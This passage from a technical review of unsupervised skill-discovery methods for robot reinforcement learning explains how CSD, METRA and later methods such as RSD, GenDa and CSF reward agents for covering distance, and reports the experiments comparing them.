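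Rescaling LSD's state variables had not made it manipulate the object, and neither did replacing its spectral normalization with a Lagrange multiplier while keeping the straight-line distance. These ablations suggest that the learned distance is necessary, but they don't show which part of it matters. The version of LSD rescaled by a running estimate was already close to CSD. In CSD, the variances also depend on the current state, and the formula squares each variable's deviation from a prediction. Park and colleagues didn't test these differences separately.

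The Kitchen environment has more things to move, including a microwave door, a kettle, a light switch, cabinet doors and burner controls. Each method learned sixteen discrete skills over 40,000 episodes. The researchers then ran 50 randomly chosen skills and counted how many of 13 tasks the robot completed at least once. CSD averaged about 10 tasks, DIAYN 4, LSD 2 and DADS 0.

This is a lenient test, since one success in fifty attempts is enough and five of the thirteen tasks involve the kettle. But the same rule applied to every method, and CSD again did best when a second network had to choose among each method's skills for a given task. LSD scored low. In a kitchen where moving the arm is the easiest way to cover distance, its reward for straight-line distance did no better than rewarding distinguishable behaviour.

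To see whether CSD's priorities changed during training, Park and colleagues tracked the weight on three of the tasks. They calculated vᵀΣ(s)⁻¹v, where v is a vector with a 1 for the variable linked to a task and zeros elsewhere. With separate variances, this is 1 divided by that variable's variance. The weight on moving the sliding cabinet door was high early on and fell as the agent learned to move it. The agent then learned to lift the kettle and later to open the microwave, and the weights on those tasks fell in turn.

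Some of this pattern follows from the formula, because the fitted variance has to rise when the agent starts moving something often. The stronger evidence is that the agent went on to new objects and could complete more and more tasks.

CSD also works when the robot has no objects to manipulate. With sixteen discrete skills, it covered more ground than LSD, DIAYN and DADS on the Ant and HalfCheetah, and it also learned to rotate and flip. Park and colleagues explain that the robot's overall position is hard to change in these environments. An untrained robot can swing its legs at any time, but it has to coordinate them to get anywhere, so rewarding difficult changes on an open floor also makes the agent travel.

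### What "controllability" means here

In control theory, a system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other. Park and colleagues note that they use the word differently, to mean an agent's ability to manipulate things that are hard to control, such as external objects. They calculate something narrower still, which is only how improbable a change is under the agent's current behaviour. A change may be improbable because it takes skill, or because the agent has never tried it.

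CSD therefore rewards an agent most for changes it has only begun to make, and less once they are routine, rather than for how much control it has. An agent that has learned to move the kettle reliably gets less reward for moving it than it did while learning, and can gain more by learning to move the microwave door. The formula puts no upper limit on how much a very rare change can count, although other parts of the training may.

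A weight that has fallen can rise again. If the agent stopped moving the kettle, the model would eventually fit a smaller variance to the kettle's position, and moving it would earn more reward. This might help the agent retain old skills, but Park and colleagues don't test the idea separately. Because the weights change, the same movement can earn different rewards at different points in training, so a rising reward doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is moving things further.

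### Several objects, slow movements and camera images

Later experiments suggest that the contrast with LSD depends on the set-up. Rho and colleagues trained a simulated Franka robot arm that started as far as possible from a cube. All methods received the full state. LSD, CSD and METRA learned to move the cube, though not very far, while DIAYN and DADS did not learn to move it at all. The cube's position and orientation made up seven of the sixteen numbers in the state, which may have helped LSD learn to move it. Rho and colleagues' own method, which measures distance by changes in a language model's description of the scene, moved the cube 0.5 metres on average, five times as far as the next best method.

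CSD has had more trouble with many objects at once. *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Stone and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that gives each object its own part of the skill code. Its reward is based on mutual information and has no distance term, yet it beat CSD on most of the paper's tasks, especially when one controller had to direct ten particles. In these tests, Hu and colleagues left the robot's body state out of the skill objective for every method, which removed the distraction that CSD was designed to overcome.

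Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah trace the difficulty to CSD's use of a single number for each transition. If one object makes a rare move while another makes a routine one, that number can't be used to tell which object made the rare move. Their method, SUSD, therefore calculates a separate weight for each object. They tested the methods in a different kitchen, where the four tasks were to put butter or a meatball in a pot and to place the pot on a stove or a target. Randomly chosen skills from CSD, LSD and METRA never completed any of the tasks in eight runs, while SUSD's completed all four at least occasionally. However, SUSD needs someone to divide the state into objects in advance, which is the kind of human guidance CSD was meant to avoid.

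The CSD paper lists two further limitations. The first is that CSD may miss skills that involve slow movement, because the underlying scheme favours large changes. Squaring the distance probably makes this worse, since halving the length of a step divides its contribution by four.

The CSD paper tests the method only on state variables. It leaves camera images to future work and suggests that a separate network could first learn to represent the robot and the objects. In the METRA paper, Park and colleagues describe CSD's distance as a scaled version of Euclidean distance and say that neither applies directly to images.

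## METRA: rewarding distance measured in time steps

LSD and CSD calculate distance from the numbers that describe a state, so they are poorly suited to camera images. METRA, short for Metric-Aware Abstraction, instead measures distance as the number of time steps an agent needs to get from one state to another. Park and colleagues present it as the first unsupervised method to learn, from images alone, varied ways of moving two difficult simulated robots.

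### Counting steps instead of comparing pixels

Suppose a camera follows a robot across a floor that fades slowly from red to blue. Swinging a leg across the middle of the picture changes many pixels sharply, while walking a metre changes the floor's shade only slightly. The Euclidean distance between images can therefore be larger for the leg swing than for the walk.

Counting steps reverses the order, because the robot may need five steps to swing its leg and two hundred to cross the floor. The *temporal distance* d_temp(x, y) is the smallest number of environment steps that can take the agent from state x to state y, and it is infinite if no sequence of actions leads there. It depends on what the robot can do, so it stays the same whether the state is given in metres, centimetres or pixels, as long as the description distinguishes one state from another. This condition mattered for the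 floors in the experiments.

Finding the quickest route between every two images would be hard, but METRA avoids this with a short theorem about single steps.

### From mutual information to the cost of moving probability

Mutual information compares two distributions. One is p(s,z), which describes the states and skill codes that occur together. The other is p(s)p(z), which describes the same states and codes after someone has shuffled the pairs. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which takes no account of how far apart the states are. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, replaced that divergence with the Wasserstein distance:

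I_W(S;Z) = W(p(s,z), p(s)p(z)).

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions, pictured as heaps of earth, is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other. Work here means the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves.

Suppose two equally likely skills end at −a and +a. In the real pairs, each skill appears with its own end point. After shuffling, half the pairs have the wrong end point, and correcting each of those means moving it a distance of 2a. The average distance over all pairs is therefore ½ × 2a = a. Skills that end one centimetre either side of the start score 0.01, and skills that end ten metres either side score 10, although the mutual information is log 2 in both cases.

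When a is large, changing the skill code repairs a wrong pair over a shorter distance than moving the end point does. If changing a code counts as a fixed distance c, the measure can never exceed c/2, however far the agent travels. METRA's objective has no such upper limit, because of a simplification described below.

Ozair and colleagues developed their measure for image recognition rather than robotics, but to address the same weakness of mutual information. It requires choosing a distance beforehand, and they used Euclidean distance in all their experiments. METRA uses the same measure with a distance measured in time steps.

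### Turning the measure into a reward

Nobody can search through every way of moving probability between states. *Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality* offers another route to the same number. Give every pair of a state and a code a score f(s,z), under the rule that the scores of two pairs may differ by no more than the distance between the pairs. Then

I_W(S;Z) = the largest possible value of E_real[f(s,z)] − E_shuffled[f(s,z)],

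where the averages run over the real and the shuffled pairs. One half of this is easy to see. Moving some probability a distance d changes its score by at most d, so the gap between the averages can't exceed the cost of the move. The theorem adds that the best scoring rule closes the gap completely. In the example, a rule that gives matched pairs a and mismatched pairs −a has an average of a on the real pairs and 0 on the shuffled ones, which again makes a.

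A neural network could learn f directly, and the agent's reward would be f(s,z) minus the average of f(s,z′) over other randomly drawn codes z′. This needs many extra calculations for every transition, so Park and colleagues simplify the objective.

They start by splitting the score into a part for the state and a part for the code, f(s,z) = φ(s)ᵀψ(z). With enough dimensions, they prove, such a product can approximate any continuous score as closely as one likes, at least on bounded spaces. The objective becomes

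E[φ(s)ᵀψ(z)] − E[φ(s)]ᵀE[ψ(z)],

with a separate Lipschitz constraint on φ and on ψ. Park and colleagues acknowledge that separate constraints are not equivalent to the original one. The difference removes the ceiling of c/2. If φ(s) = s and ψ gives the two skills −1 and +1, the objective equals a for any a, because the effect of changing the code now grows with the distance travelled.

Next, they score only the last state of each episode, as VIC did, and replace ψ(z) with z itself. If the codes average to zero, the second term vanishes. The rest splits into LSD's payment for every step, (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz. The full problem is then

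maximize E[Σ (φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t))ᵀz], subject to ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for all states s and s′ that are one step apart.

Because of these simplifications, METRA maximizes an approximation of the Wasserstein dependency measure. A network with two latent dimensions can't represent every possible score, and fixing ψ(z) = z means that each skill corresponds to one straight direction in latent space.

### Why it is enough to limit single steps

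The constraint above applies only to neighbouring states, whereas a Lipschitz constraint should hold for every pair. Park and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent when distance means temporal distance. To see why, suppose the agent can go from A to B, from B to C and from C to D in one step each, and there is no shorter route.

If φ obeys the limit for every pair, it obviously obeys it for neighbours, whose temporal distance is 1. For the other direction, assume only that φ places neighbours at most 1 apart. A straight line is never longer than a detour, so

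‖φ(A) − φ(D)‖ ≤ ‖φ(A) − φ(B)‖ + ‖φ(B) − φ(C)‖ + ‖φ(C) − φ(D)‖ ≤ 1 + 1 + 1 = 3,

and 3 is the temporal distance from A to D. The same argument works for a shortest route of any length k, with k ones on the right. If no route exists, the temporal distance is infinite and there is nothing to check.

So the training program never has to compute a temporal distance. It only has to limit each step the agent has taken to a latent length of at most 1. This limit is the same for every step, which also avoids CSD's problem with small steps.

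Training covers only the steps the agent has recorded, whereas the theorem covers every step possible in the environment. If a door leads straight from A to D but the agent has never opened it, the true temporal distance is 1, yet φ may still place the two states 3 apart. The limit METRA enforces is therefore closer to the number of steps along routes the agent has found.

The constraint also encourages speed. Suppose a point can move up to one metre per step along a line. If φ gave every half-metre step a latent length of 1, full-speed steps would have a length of 2 and violate the constraint. Once the recorded episodes include full-speed movement, an evenly spaced φ can give a half-metre step a length of only 0.5. An agent that moves slowly therefore earns less reward than one that keeps moving at full speed.

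### The algorithm

Training repeats a short loop.

1. Start with an untrained policy π(a|s,z), an untrained φ, a Lagrange multiplier λ of 30 and an empty *replay buffer*, which is a store of past transitions.
2. Draw a code z, run the policy with it for one episode, and store each transition together with z. Do this for eight episodes.
3. Take 256 stored transitions at random and adjust φ to raise the average of (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz + λ min(ε, 1 − ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖²), where ε is 0.001.
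4. Adjust λ to lower the average of λ min(ε, 1 − ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖²).
5. Use soft actor-critic to train the policy on the reward (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz.
6. Repeat the last three operations, 50 times for the Ant and up to 200 times for the robots with cameras, then collect eight new episodes.

When λ is 30 and φ stretches a step to a length of 1.2, the bracket is 1 − 1.44 = −0.44, and the penalty is about 13. That step can add at most 1.2 to the reward, because METRA scales continuous codes to length 1. If φ makes the step 0.8 long, the bracket is 0.36, but the minimum cuts it to 0.001. Multiplying by λ gives a bonus of only 0.03, so there is almost no gain from making steps shorter than the limit.

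METRA's penalty and automatic adjustment of λ closely resemble CSD's, but the constant 1 replaces the learned distance. METRA therefore doesn't need a model that predicts the next state, which saves considerable computation when each state is an image. Park and colleagues left DADS out of their image experiments because its predictive model would have required too much computation.

### The longest directions first

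φ has only as many dimensions as the skill code, so it has to discard most of what it could record about a state. Training favours the differences that take the agent longest to cross. An Ant can rearrange its legs in a few steps, but it can keep walking until the episode ends. With two latent dimensions, φ came to track x and y on the Ant, and also on a humanoid that φ saw only through a camera.

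Park and colleagues compare this to principal component analysis, or PCA, a standard way to summarize a cloud of data points by the few directions in which it spreads most. Their Theorem C.2 shows that the two coincide exactly under a list of assumptions:

- The objective is the square of METRA's, E[(φ(s_T)ᵀz)²], which makes the mathematics easier.
- Some Euclidean space, possibly with many dimensions, contains a point for every state, and the straight-line distance between any two points equals the temporal distance between the states.
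- Those points fill an ellipsoid, and φ is a linear function of them.
- Codes come from a standard normal distribution, and chance plays no part in the starting state or the effects of actions.
- The agent can reach every state within one episode.

Under these conditions, the best φ with d dimensions keeps the d longest axes of the ellipsoid. The Lipschitz constraint prevents φ from stretching any direction, so φ can give full weight to at most d perpendicular directions. The objective is the sum of the ellipsoid's squared half-lengths along those directions. For example, if the half-lengths are 100 steps east–west, 80 steps north–south and 3 steps for changes of posture, a two-dimensional φ that keeps both floor directions scores 10,000 + 6,400 = 16,400. One that keeps east–west and posture scores 10,000 + 9 = 10,009.

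Few real environments meet the conditions. A point that moves at a fixed top speed across an open plane does, but a ring-shaped corridor doesn't, because it has two equally short routes between opposite sides and Euclidean space allows only one. Worlds with one-way changes don't meet them either. The last assumption, that the world is small enough to cross in one episode, matters most for how far an agent will go. Because of it, the theorem shows which directions METRA favors but not where travel would stop in a world without edges.

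The comparison explains why larger codes give more variety. Park and colleagues trained the Ant and HalfCheetah with continuous codes of one, two and four dimensions and with 2 to 24 discrete skills. Diversity generally rose with the size of the code. With discrete codes, METRA also found backflips and still poses.

### Walking from camera images

The experiments used five environments. Quadruped and Humanoid simulate a four-legged robot and a human figure, and both come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a widely used set of simulations. Kitchen is a version of the robot kitchen from the CSD experiments.

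| Environment | What the agent receives | Skill codes | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 29 state variables | 2 dimensions | 200 |
| HalfCheetah | 18 state variables | 16 discrete | 200 |
| Quadruped | Camera images | 4 dimensions | 400 |
| Humanoid | Camera images | 2 dimensions | 400 |
| Kitchen | Camera images | 24 discrete | 50 |

Park and colleagues compared METRA with eleven earlier methods, though not all eleven in every environment. Four of these methods learn skills: DIAYN, DADS, LSD and CIC. CIC combines mutual information with a bonus for exploring. Six others mainly reward an agent for finding something new or hard to predict. The last, LEXA, explores in a similar way and trains a separate policy to reach goals. Most comparisons used eight runs with different random seeds.

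The researchers measured coverage by running 48 randomly chosen skills and counting the floor cells the robot reached or the kitchen tasks it completed. METRA had the best coverage in most environments. It was the only method that learned to move around with the Quadruped or Humanoid robot, and it did so in all eight runs.

The exploration methods struggled even with the Ant. A legged robot can always find a combination of joint angles it hasn't tried, so it can keep earning a reward for novelty without going anywhere. For this comparison, Park and colleagues counted every cell the robot visited during training, which favours methods that keep trying new things, but METRA still did better in most environments. The exploration methods did fairly well in Kitchen, where there are fewer things to do.

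The skills were also useful for specific tasks. In five tasks that involved reaching goals or clearing hurdles, a second network chose a skill every 25 or 50 steps. METRA had the best or nearly the best score on all five, over four runs each. METRA can also head for a goal without more training, using the same rule as LSD, and in all five environments it did this better than LEXA, DIAYN and LSD.

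In the image experiments, the floors under Quadruped and Humanoid change colour gradually with the x and y position, so the agent can infer its location from the image. Park and colleagues say they used no prior knowledge, and they did not specify which variables φ should track. But on a plain floor, two distant spots could produce the same image. φ would then have to map them to the same latent point, and the agent would get no reward for walking from one to the other. The coloured floor puts position into the observations, much as the x and y coordinates do for the Ant. All the methods were tested on the same floors, so the comparison is fair, but the result applies to images in which position is visible.

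The results also don't establish that METRA works because of the Wasserstein measure. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) notes that Zheng and colleagues have analysed METRA as a form of mutual-information learning.

### Limits of the objective

One of the limitations Park and colleagues list is that the latent distance between two states is the same in both directions, as in CSD. A change that is slow to make but quick to undo therefore brings no more reward than its reversal. They consider this harmless in their own environments, where most changes are about as easy to reverse as to make.

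The usual remedy is a *quasimetric*, a distance that can differ depending on the direction of travel. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) reviews several that a neural network can learn. It is unclear whether using one would help. *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025), which uses temporal distance as an exploration bonus rather than to learn skills, found almost no difference between symmetric and asymmetric versions in its tests. However, those tests are weak evidence about environments with many breakable objects.

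Setting ψ(z) = z creates another limitation, because a skill then earns its reward by moving in a straight line through latent space. The path can curve in the real world, since φ is nonlinear, but a movement that ends where it began earns nothing in total. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) reports this problem with repetitive motions.

METRA also needs a lot of data. For Quadruped and Humanoid, it makes one training update for every sixteen simulator steps. Park and colleagues attributed the need for data mainly to their use of plain soft actor-critic and suggested that a more efficient learning algorithm would help. They had not tested METRA in other kinds of environments, such as Atari games, or in environments whose rules change over time.

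### METRA as the method to beat

By 2025, METRA had become a standard baseline. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) used it to build an initial library of skills and found that it generally outperformed DIAYN. Other teams have kept METRA's basic reward or its limit on step length and looked for weaknesses in other parts of the method.

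METRA is weak in mazes because it draws its directions uniformly. This suits an open floor, but in a maze some directions lead quickly to a wall and others to long corridors. *Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2025) presents a method called RSD that spends more practice on skills that are still improving. For each code z, RSD compares the reward the agent expects now with what it expected at the previous stage of training. A large rise means the agent is still learning the skill. A second policy learns to propose codes with large rises, and RSD keeps up to fifteen generations of these proposals so that the agent doesn't forget old skills.

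RSD also confines φ to a box, with every coordinate between −1 and 1, and treats the code z as a point in the box instead of a direction. The reward for a step is ‖z − φ(s)‖ − ‖z − φ(s′)‖, the reduction in latent distance to that point. An agent that overshoots the point loses reward, whereas METRA keeps rewarding an agent as long as it keeps moving along z.

In three mazes, RSD reached more places than METRA, LSD, DIAYN and DADS. DIAYN and DADS hardly got past the first corner. Zhang and colleagues think METRA's PCA-like preference for the main directions makes its skills too similar in mazes. The gaps were smaller when they gave the agents goals without further training. RSD reached 81 percent of goals with a simple point robot and 51 percent with an Ant in a large maze, compared with 78 and 44 percent for METRA when it recomputed its code at every step. In an image-based kitchen with 24-dimensional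 codes, RSD completed an average of 5.1 of seven tasks and METRA 3.9, over three runs.

On the open-floor Ant, METRA and LSD covered more ground than RSD. Zhang and colleagues explain that all directions are equally promising there, so choosing among them gains nothing, and that RSD also has to learn to stop at many different distances. METRA's cruder codes are an advantage if the aim is only to get far away on open ground.

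Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, found that even on open ground METRA often learned clusters of nearly identical skills, with gaps between the directions they covered. They kept METRA's reward and step limit but built the robot's symmetry into the networks, so that an Ant that learns to walk east can also walk north by rotating the skill code by 90 degrees. This version covered more ground than METRA on the Ant and on an image-based Quadruped. To preserve the symmetry, they left the Ant's observations unscaled, which made the results vary more between runs. They also repainted Quadruped's floor for this purpose, so that its colour depended on distance from the centre.

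Although temporal distance does not depend on how a state is described, it changes with the layout of the environment. The number of steps between two places depends on the walls between them, so a φ trained in one maze encodes that maze. Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban (2026), in *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation*, make this criticism of HILP, a relative of METRA that learns from recorded data. HILP's skills spread well through the training maze but transferred poorly to new ones.

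*Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, Sungkyunkwan University, ICML, July 2026) addresses both data efficiency and transfer. It attributes METRA's need for large amounts of data to its replay buffer. Each episode is stored with the code z that produced it, but φ and the policy keep changing. An episode recorded when z meant "north-east" stays in the buffer after z has come to mean "south", and training still treats the old pair as correct.

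Their method, GenDa, gives each stored episode a new code, the direction from φ(s_0) to φ(s_T) under the current φ. Relabelling alone could fail, because φ could send every episode in the same direction and every label would still be right. GenDa therefore adds a term that pushes the directions of different episodes apart. When the researchers increased the number of updates per simulator step, METRA became unstable, whereas GenDa could use the extra updates. This suggests that the more efficient learning algorithm proposed in the METRA paper would not have been enough on its own.

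GenDa also changes the policy's input. METRA's training episodes in these environments always start from the same place, and when the GenDa team moved the starting point, the same code produced different paths. GenDa instead gives the policy an encoding of the state that leaves out whatever φ already records, which is mostly position. The table shows the share of goals each method reached, averaged over four runs, after a second network had learned to choose among the method's skills.

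| Robot and task | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, fixed start | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Humanoid, random start | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Humanoid, harder maze | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Quadruped, fixed start | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Quadruped, random start | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Dog, fixed start | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Humanoid from images, fixed start | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Quadruped from images, fixed start | 0.60 | 0.64 |

METRA is competitive on Quadruped with a fixed start but collapses with random starts, even though those starts were only a few metres from the usual one. This is probably because, during training, the agent mostly reaches places east of the start while running an eastward skill, so it gets little practice at going west from there. METRA failed differently on Dog, a robot with 226 state variables and 38 action variables, for which it learned no useful skills. GenDa also needed less data. After 2 million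 simulator steps, a fifth of its full training, it already beat METRA's scores on all four tasks for the state-based Humanoid.

To check what information φ retains from an image, the team also trained a separate network to reconstruct the image from φ(s). The network recovered mainly the floor's colour and lost most of the robot's posture. This fits the PCA account, since floor colour indicates position. It also means that changing the floor's colours can reduce coverage. On floors with new colour gradients, Quadruped's coverage fell to 23 percent of the original without GenDa's special encoding, compared with 62 percent with it.

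GenDa keeps METRA's distance reward. Park, Oh and colleagues write that the objective "inherently encourages large-scale movements", which makes it harder to learn the small, precise movements that handling objects requires. Their changes don't address this drawback.

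## A reanalysis of METRA: is distance doing the work?

Park and colleagues credit METRA's success to replacing mutual information with a measure that takes distance into account. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can a MISL Fly?* that mutual information can explain most of that success. MISL stands for "mutual information skill learning", and Benjamin Eysenbach, who led the work on DIAYN, is a co-author. The paper's explanation uses I(S,S′;Z), which measures how much a transition from s to s′ reveals about the skill, whereas DIAYN used single states. The researchers examine METRA's two updates separately, first the one that trains φ and then the one that trains the policy.

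### A limit on the average step

METRA's theorem about temporal distance requires every step to have a latent length of at most 1. To enforce this exactly, training would need a separate multiplier for each pair of neighbouring states, but METRA has a single multiplier λ for all of them. Write δ = φ(s′) − φ(s) for one latent step. According to Zheng and colleagues, the problem METRA solves in practice is

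maximize E[δᵀz], subject to E‖δ‖² ≤ 1,

where the averages run over recorded transitions. Their Proposition 1 states that the best φ makes the average squared length exactly 1. If the average were 0.25, doubling φ would raise it to 1 and also double the objective, so the smaller φ couldn't have been the best.

Individual steps can exceed a limit on the average if other steps are short enough. If half the recorded steps have a latent length of 0.2 and the other half 1.4, the average squared length is (0.04 + 1.96)/2 = 1. A route of 100 long steps could then have a latent length of 140, although its temporal distance is at most 100.

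To test the proposition, Zheng and colleagues trained METRA on the Ant for 20 million simulator steps and measured the squared length of 10,000 transitions from the replay buffer. The mean was 0.9884. Individual values were spread around the mean, so φ did not keep every step within the limit. This spread is more telling than the mean, because a strict limit would also produce a mean close to 1 if nearly every step reached it.

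The proof covers a slightly simplified METRA. The minimum in METRA's published penalty, λ min(ε, 1 − ‖δ‖²), keeps short steps from offsetting long ones. Zheng and colleagues leave out ε because it is small, but this also removes the minimum. In the example above, the minimum would make the average penalty term about −0.48λ, and λ would keep rising until the long steps shrank. The measurements therefore support the claim that METRA's limit is loose in practice better than the proposition does.

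Suppose φ were limited only on average and could assign any latent step to each transition. The best step would be proportional to the average of the skill codes that produce the transition. That average is zero when every skill makes the transition equally often, so the step has no length, while a transition made by only one skill gets a step as long as any. Latent length would then measure how clearly a transition identifies its skill, rather than how much time it takes. A real φ has less freedom, because the latent steps around any closed loop must add up to zero.

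### Training φ without the constraint

*Contrastive learning* trains a network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. Here, a matching pair is a transition and the skill code that produced it, and a mismatched pair is the same transition with a randomly drawn code z′. If δᵀz is the score for each pair, a known bound gives

I(S,S′;Z) ≥ E[δᵀz] − E[log E_{z′} exp(δᵀz′)].

The first term is METRA's objective. The second lowers the total when a transition also scores highly with random codes.

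Proposition 2 connects this second term to METRA's penalty. For codes of length 1 drawn evenly from all directions in d dimensions, log E_{z′} exp(δᵀz′) is approximately ‖δ‖²/(2d) when δ is short. METRA's simplified penalty is also proportional to ‖δ‖². METRA's loss for φ therefore approximates the contrastive bound, up to a constant.

The approximation is good at the step lengths METRA usually produces. In two dimensions, a latent step of length 1 gives an exact value of 0.236 and an approximate value of 0.25, but at length 10 the values are about 7.9 and 25. To check the relationship, Zheng and colleagues plotted the exact term against ‖δ‖² for their trained Ant. The points lay close to a line with a slope of 0.2309, compared with a predicted 0.25. They expect the same in higher dimensions but tested only two dimensions.

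The match also requires λ to equal 1/(2d), or 0.25 in two dimensions, but METRA adjusts λ as it trains. In the simplified version, λ would settle at 0.5 if every latent step had length 1 and pointed along its code. The two losses have a similar form, but METRA may weight the two terms differently from the bound.

Zheng and colleagues also found that the trained φ had two statistical properties typical of contrastive learning. Latent steps for a given code were roughly normally distributed around it, and the directions of steps across all codes were spread evenly. This only weakly supports their account, because METRA draws its codes evenly from all directions and rewards latent steps for following them, so its original explanation predicts much the same pattern.

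The direct test is more persuasive. The researchers replaced METRA's loss for φ with the contrastive one and kept the rest of the algorithm. On the Ant, this version covered as much ground as the original. That result doesn't seem to require the Wasserstein measure or an explicit limit on step length, although the researchers ran this comparison on only one robot.

### The penalty METRA leaves out

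DIAYN and similar methods train the discriminator and the policy on the same bound, but METRA rewards its policy with only the first term of the contrastive bound, δᵀz. Zheng and colleagues call the omitted second term the *anti-exploration term*. It is roughly −‖δ‖²/(2d), so adding it to the reward would penalize each latent step according to its length, whatever its direction.

LSD had already dropped a similar penalty from VIC's formula, but that penalty applied to the displacement over a whole episode. The table shows how the per-step term affects the reward in two dimensions when the latent step points exactly along z.

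| Latent length of the step | METRA's reward | Reward with the term restored |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.22 |

For short steps, the two rewards are almost the same. For long steps, METRA's reward grows in proportion to step length, while the full bound grows only logarithmically, much as mutual information did for skills observed through a noisy sensor.

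Zheng and colleagues' own method, Contrastive Successor Features (CSF), trains φ with the contrastive loss and normally uses METRA's reward. When they restored the term, CSF failed to discover skills on the Ant.

The table doesn't fully explain this failure, because a robot whose latent steps have length 1 would still earn 0.76 per step for following its code. The failure may begin early in training, when the policy still moves without regard to z. At that stage, δᵀz averages to zero and only the penalty for length remains. With latent steps of length 1, the average reward is about −0.24 per step, compared with zero for standing still. The full bound therefore favors standing still until the policy has learned to move in a useful direction. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

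Proposition 3 offers an information-theoretic reading of the shorter reward. It states that

E[δᵀz] ≤ I(S,S′;Z) − I(S,S′;δ).

The right-hand side is an *information bottleneck*, an objective that favours keeping information about one thing, here the skill, and discarding everything else about the transition. In the slides for their 2025 talk at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Zheng and colleagues summarized the point as "Maximizing MI [mutual information] is not enough".

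Proposition 3 is less secure than the experiment. Its proof replaces I(S,S′;δ) with an estimate based on samples. This matters because δ is a fixed function of s and s′, and the true mutual information between continuous variables is generally infinite when one is a function of the other. The proof also uses the approximation for short steps and sets the average squared step length to 1. Proposition 1 gives that average for transitions in the replay buffer, which mostly come from older versions of the policy. But Proposition 3 concerns the current policy, and the reward encourages that policy to take longer latent steps, which would raise the average that the proof holds fixed.

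### How CSF compares with METRA

CSF changes METRA in two ways. It trains φ with the contrastive loss, and it replaces the usual estimate of future reward with *successor features*. In soft actor-critic, a network predicts one number for each action, the total expected future reward. CSF's network instead predicts a vector, the discounted sum of future latent steps. The inner product of this vector with z gives the expected future reward, because the reward is a linear function of z. The policy then learns to choose actions that make this inner product large.

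The change removes λ's starting value, its learning rate and ε, but it adds a coefficient ξ that multiplies the second term of the contrastive loss. Zheng and colleagues set ξ to 5. On the Ant, with five runs per setting, values of 2, 5 and 10 gave better coverage than 0.5 or 1. METRA, by contrast, was robust to the three settings that CSF removes, although this check used only two runs per setting.

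Zheng and colleagues point out that the loss is still a lower bound on mutual information when ξ is above 1, though a looser one. The coefficient may also limit the length of latent steps, as METRA's constraint does. Suppose a transition identifies its two-dimensional code perfectly and its latent step points along that code. The best latent length is then about 0.41 with ξ = 5 and about 1.16 with ξ = 2. With ξ = 1 there is no best length, since a longer step always improves the loss slightly. With ξ = 0.5, the loss keeps improving in proportion to length. Real transitions are more ambiguous, which limits φ when ξ is 1. Even so, the values of ξ that worked best are those that give latent steps a finite best length.

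The researchers compared the two methods on METRA's five environments and on Robobin, in which a robot arm reaches for and pushes objects. They ran ten seeds of each. The table groups the environments by result.

| Test | CSF ahead | Roughly level | METRA ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Robobin | Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid, Kitchen | Quadruped |
| Reaching goals without further training | Ant | HalfCheetah, Robobin | Quadruped, Humanoid, Kitchen |
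| Tasks in which a second network chooses skills | Ant | HalfCheetah hurdles | Quadruped and, by a little, HalfCheetah and Humanoid goals |

To test goal-reaching, Zheng and colleagues measured the share of the episode that the robot spent at the goal. METRA's own tests used a different measure of success, and they note that a robot can pass through a goal and overshoot it.

The results support the claim that CSF performs roughly as well as METRA. But the two methods did not always use the same kind of code. On Humanoid, CSF used eight-dimensional codes and METRA used two-dimensional ones. On HalfCheetah, CSF used two-dimensional codes, while METRA used sixteen discrete skills. Both methods are sensitive to this choice, CSF more than METRA. Neither gave stable results in MiniHack, a game-like environment where the agent had to find its way between five rooms whose layout changed.

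A later comparison by another team is less favourable to CSF. Park, Oh and colleagues ran both CSF and METRA on seventeen tasks, with four seeds each, as part of their 2026 tests of GenDa. METRA's clearest lead was on the state-based Quadruped with a fixed start, where it reached 81 percent of goals and CSF reached 50 percent. It also led on Quadruped from images, by 60 percent to 40. On Humanoid from images the methods were about level, at 35 and 36 percent. CSF had higher averages in the easier mazes, but the results varied so much between runs that these averages are weak evidence. Neither method exceeded 1 percent on any task with the Dog or Fish robots.

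METRA's advantage on Quadruped agrees with what Zheng and colleagues found. The size of that advantage is harder to interpret, because the GenDa team gave both methods two-dimensional codes on Quadruped and Humanoid, where Zheng and colleagues used four and eight dimensions for CSF. The GenDa team also describes CSF and METRA together as "metric-aware" methods, in contrast to DIAYN, even though CSF's loss for φ comes from mutual information.

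### Where the distance comes from

Switching from I(S;Z) to I(S,S′;Z) does not by itself give an agent a reason to travel. The new quantity has the same maximum and does not depend on scale either, so a robot can still reach that maximum just by holding a different pose for each skill. Zheng and colleagues suggest that focusing on changes of state encourages coverage, but something other than mutual information has to reward larger changes more.

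An ablation on the form of the score points to the cause. CSF normally scores a transition by (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz. One variant replaced φ(s′) − φ(s) with the output of an unrestricted network that took both states as input. This variant can represent any score that CSF can, and many others, so it should be able to estimate mutual information at least as well, but its coverage on the Ant was far worse.

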